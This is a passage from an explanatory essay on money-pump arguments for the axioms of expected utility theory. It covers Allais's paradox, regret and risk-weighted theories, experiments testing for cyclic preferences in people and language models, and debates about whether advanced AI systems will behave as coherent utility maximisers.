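Taking 0.89·u($1M) from each side and adding 0.89·u($0) gives

0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0)

and this means preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4.

Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks. Without those tickets, both choices are between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Frieda wanted the gamble on $5 million before the draw, but once she heard that one of the other eleven tickets had come up, she preferred the sure million. By independence, she should still prefer the safer option when an 89% chance of nothing is mixed into both, which means preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4. But she prefers gamble 4. Someone who makes the same choices in both pairs but prefers the 10/11 chance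 to the sure million breaks the axiom in the first pair instead, where the 89% chance mixed into both options is of a million.

Leonard Savage at first made the common choices, which violated his own theory, and then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Allais saw no error. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was arguing about "the rational man" and not the "real man". Allais thought that a prudent person might well choose a certain million over a gamble with even a tiny risk of nothing, but try for the bigger prize when nothing was the likely result anyway. He also argued that the same 1% chance of nothing weighs more when it stands alone, as in gamble 2, than when it is added to an 89% chance of nothing, as in gamble 4.

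Second thoughts like Savage's can't settle whether everyone should follow the axioms. Hammond discusses a proposal by the economist Gilboa that conduct is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing her choices analysed. Hammond points out that this allows for people who would regret following the axioms. A money pump is supposed to give even them a reason to comply.

### Paying to block an offer

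In Thoma's example, Frieda paid a fee before the draw to bind herself to the gamble on $5 million. Gustafsson's money pump for independence is similar, with an exploiter who collects the fee. Frieda holds gamble 4. The exploiter will find out whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, he will offer her a sure $1 million in place of her gamble. Before the draw, she can pay him $100 not to make that offer.

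```
Node 1: pay $100 to block the later offer?
 ├─ yes → keeps gamble 4, minus $100
 └─ no  → Chance: is the winning ticket one of 1–11?
           ├─ no (89%)  → gets nothing
           └─ yes (11%) → Node 2: swap a 10/11 chance of $5M for $1M?
                           ├─ yes → gets $1M
                           └─ no  → keeps the 10/11 chance of $5M
```

At node 2 she would take the million, so refusing to pay at node 1 gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, which is gamble 3. She prefers gamble 4, even with the fee if it is small enough, so she pays.

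| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $5M − $100 | −$100 |
| Refuse to pay, refuse the million | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| Refuse to pay, take the million | $1M | $1M | $0 |

As in Thoma's example, she ends up poorer by the fee whichever ticket wins. Paying ends the series, so the argument doesn't have to assume any more about her future rationality than the Upfront Money Pump does. It still depends on separability, because without it she could save the $100 by planning to refuse the million and keeping to the plan.

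A person with the opposite taste does something even stranger: she pays to keep a sure million dollars she already has. If the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, the exploiter will offer her a 10/11 chance of $5 million in its place, and she knows she will accept. Unless she pays, her million therefore amounts to gamble 2, which she likes less than a sure million.

Neither version requires completeness or transitivity, but both work only against people whose preference reverses. Someone might prefer the sure million to the 10/11 chance but be indifferent between gambles 3 and 4, which also breaks the axiom. Gustafsson handles this case by making the million slightly smaller, say $999,900. The person still prefers that amount for certain to the 10/11 chance. But an 11% chance of $999,900 is worse than gamble 3, so by transitivity it is also worse than gamble 4. The person's preference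 now reverses, and the pump works. Completeness rules out the remaining case, a preferential gap between gambles 3 and 4.

An exploiter can also take money from an Allais chooser without knowing how she ranks the sure million against the 10/11 chance. Gustafsson's set-up starts with a coin toss that gives her gamble 3 on heads and gamble 2 on tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to exchange gamble 3 for gamble 4, or gamble 2 for gamble 1, for $200. She would accept either exchange, which would leave her with an even chance of gamble 4 or gamble 1, less $200. Before the fee, this is exactly as good as the original coin toss, because both offer a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So if the exploiter offers before the toss to drop the later exchanges for $100, she accepts, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

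Like the lottery pump for self-regulating agents, this one relies on a judgement about which prizes are the same.

### Two ways of winning nothing

Someone who takes gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a guaranteed million. Someone who takes gamble 4 and loses also gets nothing, but she probably would have got nothing anyway. If getting nothing is worse for her in the first case, then "$0" in the table of gambles stands for two different outcomes.

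Let Frieda's utilities be 12 for $5 million, 10 for $1 million, 0 for winning nothing, and −20 for winning nothing after turning down a sure million. Gamble 1 is then worth 10, and gamble 2 is worth

0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.9

Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, and gamble 4 is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2. She makes both of Allais's choices by maximising expected utility, so she breaks none of the axioms.

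She also pays the exploiter. At node 2, keeping her gamble would be worth about 9.1, since losing would now mean losing after turning down a sure million, so she would take the million instead. The plans compare like this:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Pay | 1.2, minus the fee |
| Refuse to pay, take the million | 1.1 |
| Refuse to pay, refuse the million | 1.0 |

She gets something for her $100, as Maurice does when he pays for a holiday at home without cowardice. Paying spares her a 1% chance of the outcome she dreads, which she would have faced if she had refused both offers. It still looks like a waste if we count only money, because refusing both would have let her keep the $100. But the gamble she would give up at node 2 differs from the one she first held, because the alternative to it is now a sure million.

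Watching Frieda pay does not tell us why she pays. She may see no difference between the two ways of winning nothing, and pay because her preferences violate independence. Or she may have coherent preferences and pay to avoid a painful offer. Only on the second explanation would she prefer a 10/11 chance of $5 million to the sure million if there were no prospect of regret, because she would then value the gamble at about 10.9.

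The regret has to be severe to explain her choices. With the utilities above, winning nothing after turning down the million must be worse than −10, which is further below an ordinary loss than a million is above one. If $5 million were worth 20 to her instead of 12, that outcome would have to be worse than −90. Some people may dread regret that much, but many people who would regret losing would not regret it enough to explain their choices.

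### When regret belongs in the outcome

Broome's rule lets us count the two losses as different outcomes if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Allais's choices are then not a counterexample to independence, whether or not they are rational. If regret justifies them, the two losses are different outcomes and the choices are consistent with the axiom. If nothing justifies them, they are irrational, as the axiom implies.

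This flexibility has long worried decision theorists. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, add that splitting the outcomes does nothing to explain why the common pattern of choices seems reasonable. Once the losses in gambles 2 and 4 count as different outcomes, the two pairs of gambles no longer differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, so the axiom no longer constrains how someone's choice in one pair should relate to her choice in the other. It permits Allais's choices, but it would equally permit the reverse.

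They also object that people who appeal to regret usually count it only where it helps their case. Someone who takes the sure million misses out on another $4 million if one of tickets 2–11 is drawn, and she may regret that too. Someone who picks gamble 4 and sees ticket 1 drawn knows that gamble 3 would have paid her a million. An honest description would include all these regrets, and the verdict would then depend on how they weigh against each other.

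Asking the person why she avoided gamble 2 may not help much. Baccelli and Mongin think she could sincerely cite fear of regret without dividing up the outcomes as a theorist proposes, because anticipated regret can influence a choice in several ways. Changing the circumstances would tell us more. Suppose the draw will take place after her death and the money will go to a charity that never hears about her choice, so nobody will feel any regret. If she still picks gambles 1 and 4, the pain of regret cannot explain her choices, and adding it to the outcomes only protects the axiom. If she switches to gamble 2 in the first pair, we have some evidence that the regret was real.

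Frieda might answer that she minds having turned down a sure million even if nobody ever suffers for it. Gustafsson's sunk-cost argument against minding the past has less force here than it had against the candidate, because at node 2 Frieda can still accept the million and so avoid having turned it down. He would need a reason to think that avoiding this is not worth giving up a good gamble. If she wants only money, it isn't worth it. If she also wants to be spared a painful evening, he can treat the pain as part of the outcome, just as he can with the parent who wants to honour a fair toss.

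### Regret theory and its cycles

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden took a different approach and built regret into the rule for choosing. On each ticket, a person compares what she gets with what the rejected option would have given her. Large differences count for more than their size alone would suggest. She then adds up the results, weighted by probability. For options f and g, she chooses f if

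Σ p(s) · Q(u(f(s)) − u(g(s))) > 0

where p(s) is the probability of ticket s. A simple choice for Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, so a difference of 2 counts as 4, and one of −2 as −4.

This does not explain Allais's choices as long as the same ticket decides both gambles in a pair. With utilities of 12, 10 and 0 for the three prizes, the sure million misses out by 2 on ten tickets, and gamble 2 misses out by 10 on one ticket. Squaring these amounts and weighting them by probability gives 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 for the sure million and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for gamble 2, so the person chooses the sure million. But gambles 3 and 4 differ on the same tickets by the same amounts, so the person chooses gamble 3 over gamble 4. Baccelli and Mongin get the same result from an older rule, which minimises the largest possible regret. These rules compare options ticket by ticket, so tickets on which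 both options pay the same do not affect the choice.

The theory does produce the common pattern if a separate draw decides each gamble, which changes how the gambles are linked but not the chances of each prize. There is then a 0.10 × 0.89 = 8.9% chance that gamble 4 wins and gamble 3 loses, a difference of 12 in utility. Both win 1.1% of the time, and gamble 3 alone wins 9.9% of the time. The case for gamble 4 comes to 0.089 × 144 + 0.011 × 4 ≈ 12.9, against 0.099 × 100 = 9.9 for gamble 3. So the person now chooses gamble 4, and she still takes the sure million in the first pair.

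For the same reason, regret theory allows cyclic choices. Consider three options that depend on one draw of three equally likely cards, with the numbers standing for utilities:

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Option f beats g by 2 on the first card and loses by 1 on each of the other two. Squaring these differences gives 4 in favour of f and 1 + 1 in favour of g, so she chooses f. She chooses g over h and h over f for the same reason. All three options give the same chances of the same prizes, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between them. The cycle arises because one large regret outweighs two small ones, and a different card produces the large regret in each pair.

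Loomes and Sugden do not think this is irrational. They read "f over g" as a preference for choosing f and rejecting g over choosing g and rejecting f. Her three choices then don't rank any one thing both above and below another, because having f after rejecting g differs from having f after rejecting h. Gustafsson refuses to allow outcomes to be distinguished in this way without limit. The defence also makes it unclear what she would do in the Upfront Money Pump, where she has already refused other options by the time she reaches the last node. She pays if only the last alternative counts towards her regret, since her pairwise preferences then apply at each node. If everything she has refused counts, those preferences no longer determine what she would do.

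Regret theorists could say that regrets are real feelings and belong in the outcomes. But Baccelli and Mongin argue that a fully worked-out theory of regret either ignores the shared tickets and fails to reproduce the Allais choices, or reproduces them by giving up the principle it was meant to save, that shared tickets don't matter. They also consider disappointment, which compares a result with what the chosen gamble led one to expect. Gamble 2 pays $1.39 million on average and gamble 4 pays $500,000, so winning nothing is a bigger let-down after gamble 2. They find that a theory David Bell published in 1988 reproduces Allais's choices on this basis, but people who follow it break the principle about shared tickets.

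They break it, however, only if we describe the outcomes in terms of money. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies to Baccelli and Mongin that describing outcomes only by material goods is not the correct default. He would keep the rule of maximising expected utility, let utility depend on whatever people care about, and constrain the utility function. That seems right about disappointment, which is as much a part of the outcome as the money is, but the constraints still have to be found. A theory like Bell's, which says how much disappointment each shortfall causes, makes predictions that could turn out wrong, unlike a label added to one loss in one table.

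### Weighing risk without new outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's choices while treating winning nothing as the same outcome in every gamble. In her view, people may reasonably care about features of a whole gamble that do not belong to any one outcome, such as how bad its worst result is and how likely that result is. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a risk-averse person for whom a 20% chance of a million dollars counts more than twice as much as a 10% chance, although the million is worth the same to that person either way.

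To value a gamble in Buchak's theory, one starts with the utility of its worst outcome and then adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If a cautious person's weight is the square of the probability, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.01 and a 20% chance has a weight of 0.04. With utilities of 0, 10 and 20 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the four gambles come out as follows:

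| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 10 | 9.901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 10 | 0.121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 20 | 0.2 |

She chooses gambles 1 and 4 without regret. But she has no special outcomes to appeal to, so she has no easy answer to the pump. She would accept a 10/11 chance of $5 million in place of $1 million, because the chance is worth about 16.5 to her. She therefore pays to keep her sure million. To avoid the fee, she would have to plan to refuse the later offer and then stick to the plan against her preference. Gustafsson cites Buchak's book, among others, for this approach.

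Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can represent such people if a million dollars from a safe gamble and a million dollars from a risky one count as different outcomes with different utilities. Buchak disagrees. She holds that these people's preferences are rational and that expected utility theory cannot represent them. She also answers Rachael Briggs, who objects that anyone who weighs risk in this way loses a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak concedes that both critics have identified some disadvantages of her view.

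The dispute is partly about what the person cares about. If she would enjoy a million dollars equally wherever it came from, treating the million as several different outcomes misdescribes her, and her attitude to risk is better described as part of the rule she uses to choose. But then she gets nothing she values for the $100 the exploiter takes from her. The regretful Frieda avoids this objection only because she would find one kind of loss much worse than another.

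### A fixed price for a vanishing risk

The person who refuses even the tiniest risk of death for a second candy bar violates the remaining axiom, continuity. Suppose she holds two bars together with a tiny risk of dying. She prefers two safe bars to one, and would still prefer them after paying some small fee, perhaps a cent. She also prefers one safe bar to two bars with any risk of death. By transitivity, she would pay the cent to remove the risk, however small it is.

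This is sensible so far, but Gustafsson objects that she would pay the same cent however small the risk, whether it is one in a million, one in a trillion or smaller still. The exploiter can therefore take her cent while making the risk he removes as close to zero as he likes. She ends up with two bars minus a cent, when she could have kept, for free, a gamble that was almost certain to give her two bars.

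The opposite violation involves hope instead of fear. Someone might value eternal bliss so highly that he prefers any chance of it, however small, to some modest gain. A seller can charge him a fixed sum for a chance so small that she will almost certainly never have to deliver.

Neither person is a victim of a true money pump, because each gets something for the fee, even if it is only a minute change in a probability. Gustafsson therefore needs a further premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that can be arbitrarily small. He admits that this premise may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept. He can't avoid it by finding a better pump, because a rule for ranking gambles can violate continuity without ever leading to a sure loss. One such rule first minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break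 ties. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence.

His argument also uses the other three axioms, so anyone who has given up independence because of Allais's choices can resist part of it. He acknowledges that people who think one outcome is infinitely better or worse than another can resist it too. They should presumably pay any finite sum, not just a cent, for the slightest change in that outcome's probability. An infinite difference in value may justify this, even though it looks fanatical. The near-pump is persuasive because two candy bars with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death seem almost the same as two candy bars. A person with an infinite dread of death would deny that they are close, however small the exploiter makes the risk.

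## Looking for cycles in observed choices

The coffee drinker and the job candidate have cyclic preferences by stipulation. To find a cycle in a real person's preferences, an experimenter has to ask her to choose between A and B, then between B and C, then between C and A. Her answers reveal a cycle only if A is the same option both times and her tastes stay the same throughout. Otherwise, her three choices can form a cycle even if her preferences were never cyclic.

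People also choose differently when they face the same pair twice. That could be a change of taste, a mistake, or a sign that they are indifferent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, quote a warning from 1959 that reading every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". A test for cycles therefore needs a rule for handling inconsistent answers, and its result depends heavily on which rule the experimenter picks.

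### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known attempt to produce cycles in the laboratory. One set of gambles looked like this:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

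Tversky drew the chances as shaded sectors of a circle, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when the chances looked alike, and the better chance when they clearly differed. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose in cycles. Each of them chose between the two gambles in each of ten pairs, twenty times per pair. For six of the eight, the gambles they picked most often in each pair formed cycles of the kind he predicted. Because he had selected these students, we can't infer from this how common such people are.

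If gamble A was the same option in every pair, these students seem to have had cyclic preferences. But because the chances were shown as drawings, a student may have judged A's chance equal to B's when comparing A with B, and smaller than E's when comparing A with E. She would then have had different beliefs about A in the two comparisons. With the chances printed as fractions, she could not explain her choices this way. To deny that her preferences were cyclic, she would have to say that a 7/24 chance of $5 is a different option when the alternative is E, and under Broome's or Gustafsson's rule she would need a good reason for caring about that difference.

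### Cycles and noise

Tversky's test uses a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she should pick A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person can violate this condition without ever having a cyclic preference.

Suppose that each time someone chooses between two options, she uses one of three rankings, each a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. All three rankings are transitive, but she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle because her tastes vary from one choice to the next.

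Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore used a different test. Any strict ranking can satisfy at most two of "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". So if every choice comes from some transitive ranking, however often the ranking changes,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The person with three rankings scores exactly 2 and passes. Someone who made each of these choices 70% of the time would score 2.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. The sample also has to be large enough to rule out chance. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles and picks at random will pick a given one at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

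When they reanalysed Tversky's data and those of more than twenty other studies, they found that much of the supposed evidence for cycles was consistent with transitive preferences that vary. They also tested 18 new people on updated gambles, again repeating each pair twenty times, and found little evidence against transitivity. Dohmen and Gerasimou mention a later reanalysis by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), which allowed for indifference. It found that more than half of Tversky's subjects could count as transitive, depending on how one-sided a person's choices must be to count as a preference.

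The mixture test can also give the wrong result. Someone with one stable ranking might mistakenly choose the option she ranks lower 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 40% of the time on the third, which is harder. Her score would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so she would fail although her ranking never changed. Someone who spent half her time in one cycle and half in the reverse cycle would choose each option in a pair half the time. She would score 1.5 and pass, although her preferences were never transitive.

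### The same menus five times

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether people become more consistent with practice. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros, and repeated each menu five times. Participants did not learn their results during the experiment. Participants could postpone a choice at the risk of a small fee, so nobody had to choose between lotteries they could not compare.

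In the first round, 25% of participants violated transitivity in at least one of the five sets of three lotteries that tested it, compared with 12% in the last round. Dohmen and Gerasimou then merged each person's five answers to a menu, treating two lotteries as tied if the person had picked each at least once. About half of the participants still violated transitivity, but none had a strict cycle, in which they always took one lottery over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Most violations therefore resembled those of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste.

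Merging makes strict cycles hard to find, because one exception in fifteen choices is enough to hide a cycle. Someone with a true cycle who made a mistake in one of every twenty choices, on average, would show the cycle less than half the time. On the other hand, many of the violations in single rounds may have come from indifference. They were most common among three lotteries that all paid 12 on average, so a person who cared only about the average could have chosen in a cycle without preferring any of the lotteries to another.

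The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that tastes stay the same. When people had chosen differently in the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked which lottery they now preferred, without telling them which choice had come first. On average, 71% named their last choice and 25.5% their first. If these people were working out what they wanted as they went along, then combining an early choice with a late one could produce a cycle that their preferences never contained at any one time.

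### Money pumps on real people

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, took money from people by exploiting a well-known inconsistency. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet.

Suppose someone values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, yet would rather have the safe bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, trade her the safe bet for it, and then buy the safe bet back for $4. She again has no bets, but she has $2 less than when she started.

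Chu and Chu made trades like these with their subjects. Few people completed the cycle more than two or three times before they changed their prices or choices and the pump stopped working. This fits the review by Arkes and colleagues, who found no evidence of harm from money pumps.

We can't tell what changed just from seeing that people stopped. They may have dropped the inconsistent preferences, as Gustafsson argues they should. They may have realised that $6 was a careless answer, in which case they perhaps never had those preferences. Or they may have kept the preferences but disliked being pumped, so that the safe bet after losing $2 to this experimenter was no longer the same option they had chosen before. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to see whether the same people still priced and chose bets as before with a stranger who wasn't trying to exploit them.

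### A pump in a shopping basket

Economists also look for money pumps in records of what people bought. Suppose a shopper buys two coffees in a week when coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two teas.

| | Prices (coffee, tea) | Bought (coffee, tea) | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | $4 | $2 | $2 |
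| Week 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | $4 | $2 | $2 |

A trader who starts with two coffees can sell them to her for $4 in the first week and buy two teas for $2. In the second week he sells her the teas for $4 and buys two coffees for $2. He has his coffees back and $4 more, so the pump is worth 4. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, write the general formula as

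Σ p_t · (x_t − x_σ(t))

Here p_t is the prices in period t, x_t is the basket bought then, and x_σ(t) is the basket from another period that the trader swaps it for. The total money pump is the largest sum any reshuffling of the baskets can give. They prove that it equals the least value, measured in money, that the shopper can have wasted if she was trying to maximise the worth of her goods minus their cost.

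The measure treats coffee in the first week and coffee in the second as the same good. But if the first week was cold and the second hot, she may have wanted coffee in the first and tea in the second. She would then have got what she paid for, like the woman who swaps shirts every weekend. Buying the drinks in the cheaper order would have given her the wrong one each week.

Even if her tastes are constant, a positive sum need not mean that her preferences are cyclic. Suppose she buys three coffees at $2 each in a week when she has plenty of money, and one coffee at $1 when she is short. The first week contributes 6 − 2 = 4 and the second 1 − 3 = −2, so the sum is 2, even though she just likes coffee and bought what she could afford. Lanier and colleagues explain that a measure published by Echenique and colleagues in 2011 avoids this problem because it only uses trades that exploit a stricter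 kind of inconsistency. Her coffee-and-tea choices are inconsistent in this stricter way, because each week she could have afforded the other week's basket with money to spare. That does imply a cycle if nothing else about her changed. Her coffee-only choices are not, because she couldn't afford three coffees in the second week.

### Asking language models

An experimenter can ask the same language model every question without it remembering the earlier ones. Its tastes then cannot change during the experiment, and it starts each question without having refused any option. But its answers can still vary at random or depend on the wording and the order of the options.

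Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. The list allows 124,750 pairs, so they sampled the ones they expected to be most informative. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the two options. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. The low rate is impressive, though three random outcomes from such a varied list will often be easy to rank.

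The averaging matters because some models pick whichever option has the label "A". GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues take the model's reliance on the label at $3,000 as a sign of indifference. The model could equally have a preferential gap, and changes of thousands of dollars are too large to distinguish the two.

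Models also do well when numbers describe the options. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama models Tversky's gambles and some newer ones, in 60,000 trials. They pooled the two presentation orders but separately analyzed each of six ways of writing the chances and prizes. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 cases, all from models trained for chat or instructions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reported near-perfect transitivity for twelve models choosing investments by their average return and risk. However, changing an investment's position on the menu or adding a plainly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

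Cycles seem more common when models judge text. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models compared answers to the same question. Because the models were judging quality, the cycles may reflect poor judging rather than cyclic preferences.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used harder comparisons. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, twenty times each, which came to about 420,000 choices for each of 16 model set-ups. A better version should never be chosen less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average this held for only 59.5% of the series, ranging from 10.1% for a model without further training to 80.1% for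 Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. MINT, the laboratory behind the study, gives an example in its summary, also titled *Incoherent Values?*. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ten minutes of ordinary human happiness over saving an alligator less often than it chose ten minutes of mild happiness.

The other 40.5% is not a rate of cycles. If a model chooses a mild happiness over the alligator 90% of the time and a stronger one 80% of the time, the rate has dipped, but the model still usually prefers both to the alligator. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above half to below half. Even then, the model might have no preference between happiness and alligators and pick one only because it has to, like the shopper with her fruit.

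### One ranking, several, or none

The dispute over Tversky's students has come up again with language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models all 1,225 pairs from each of four lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which city was larger and which isotope lasted longer. When choosing whom the car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B usually picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

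Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain such choices, even with the wording and order fixed. Their test is stricter than a test for cycles. To pass, a model that picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 90% of the time, so 80% counts as a violation. They suggest that each model switches between several transitive rankings, and a mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

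The factual questions show why answers can form a cycle without involving preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between ranking Denver as the third-largest city on the list and ranking it forty-first. This was confusion about a fact, and similar confusion could produce cycles when the model compares jokes or pedestrians.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues found less support for mixtures. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They compared seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 pairs for each model. They read each model's probability of each answer directly, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

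| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Majority choices fit one ranking | 36 |
| At least 90% of choices in every pair fit one ranking | 8 |
| Choices fit a mixture of rankings | 13 |

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

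Averaging over severity assumes that a mild betrayal and a grave one belong in the same place in the ranking, which a sensible judge might deny. Averaging over order is easier to defend, since being listed first is no good reason to think an act worse. For the same reason, we cannot defend a model's reversals by counting "listed first" as part of the outcome. Either the model is close to indifferent, as *Utility Engineering* suggests, or its choices depend on order, which should not matter.

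Wasson and colleagues also recorded each answer before the model could reason. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning raised the share of series without a dip from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4 but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Models that reason before answering might therefore do better on the moral comparisons too.

None of these experiments with language models offers a series of trades. The models answer separate questions, have nothing to lose, and don't remember what they have turned down. A model whose answers form a cycle might pay in the Upfront Money Pump, or it might refuse once it saw the whole series of offers. Testing this would require giving the model the offers in order and letting it remember them.

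## Coherence arguments about advanced AI

Current language models still contradict themselves in some tests of preference. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we should not expect to catch much more capable systems doing so. Gustafsson uses money pumps to judge whether preferences are rational, but Yudkowsky uses them to predict how an AI will behave. His argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, runs roughly as follows:

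1. An agent whose choices violate the axioms will, in some situations, plainly lose something it values.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative that is cheap to find.
3. So once an agent has been through enough optimisation, people will not be able to predict specific violations, and they should think of it as maximising expected utility.

The main example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It pays $50 for a taxi each time it moves to a city it prefers. After three rides it is back in Berkeley with $150 less.

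The cycle can be removed without anyone recognising it as irrational. The agent may notice that it is wasting money and change its preferences. Its programmers may object to the taxi bills, or training that rewards it for saving money may make the trips rarer.

With foresight, this agent would take one taxi and stop, like the candidate facing the standard pump. Foresight would also prevent the loss in Arbital's second example, which is based on Allais's gambles. A switch starts at A, which gives a 10% chance of $1 million, and someone pays a cent to move it to B, which gives a 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice decide the result. If the first die shows that he can still win, his choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. He prefers the certain million, so he pays another cent to move the switch back to A. If he had foreseen this, he would not have paid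 the first cent. An advanced AI would presumably have foresight, so the Upfront Money Pump and Gustafsson's pump for independence support Yudkowsky's first step better than his own examples do.

Yudkowsky concludes only that we won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence by an advanced AI, because the AI can also work out anything that we can work out easily. He doesn't claim that it will be perfectly coherent, which would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a difficult theorem a low probability, then a little later give a higher probability to the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it, although two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone.

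Arbital also lists exceptions. Some violations may do no damage and so not be worth removing, and some kinds of optimisation may overlook certain kinds of violation. Someone might build a powerful system by running known algorithms on a great deal of hardware and preventing the system from modifying itself. There may also be something better than expected utility theory that nobody has discovered. For these reasons, the article advises against any plan for safe AI that would fail badly if the AI were not coherent.

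### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that, even if advanced AI does look like an expected-utility maximiser, this tells us very little about what it will do. Call the way the world unfolds from beginning to end a trajectory. Whatever an agent does, we can define a utility function over trajectories:

U(trajectory) = 1 if it is the one the agent in fact produces, and 0 otherwise

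The agent's behaviour maximises U. If luck also affects what happens, we can score each action instead, giving 1 point whenever the agent does what it would in fact do after that exact history, and 0 points otherwise. (If the agent could prolong the game by acting differently once, it might collect more points that way, so in that case we give it nothing from its first departure onwards.)

Expected-utility maximisers therefore include a robot that just twitches on the floor, a machine that always picks the option labelled "A", and the agent that goes round in taxis. This is the same construction that made every pattern of pairwise choices transitive by labelling each option with its alternative.

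Shah concludes in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we can't infer that an agent pursues goals just because a utility function fits its behaviour. He would expect a system that explicitly stored and maximised a utility function to pursue goals, because that function would have to be fairly simple, unlike the twitching robot's, which lists everything the robot will ever do.

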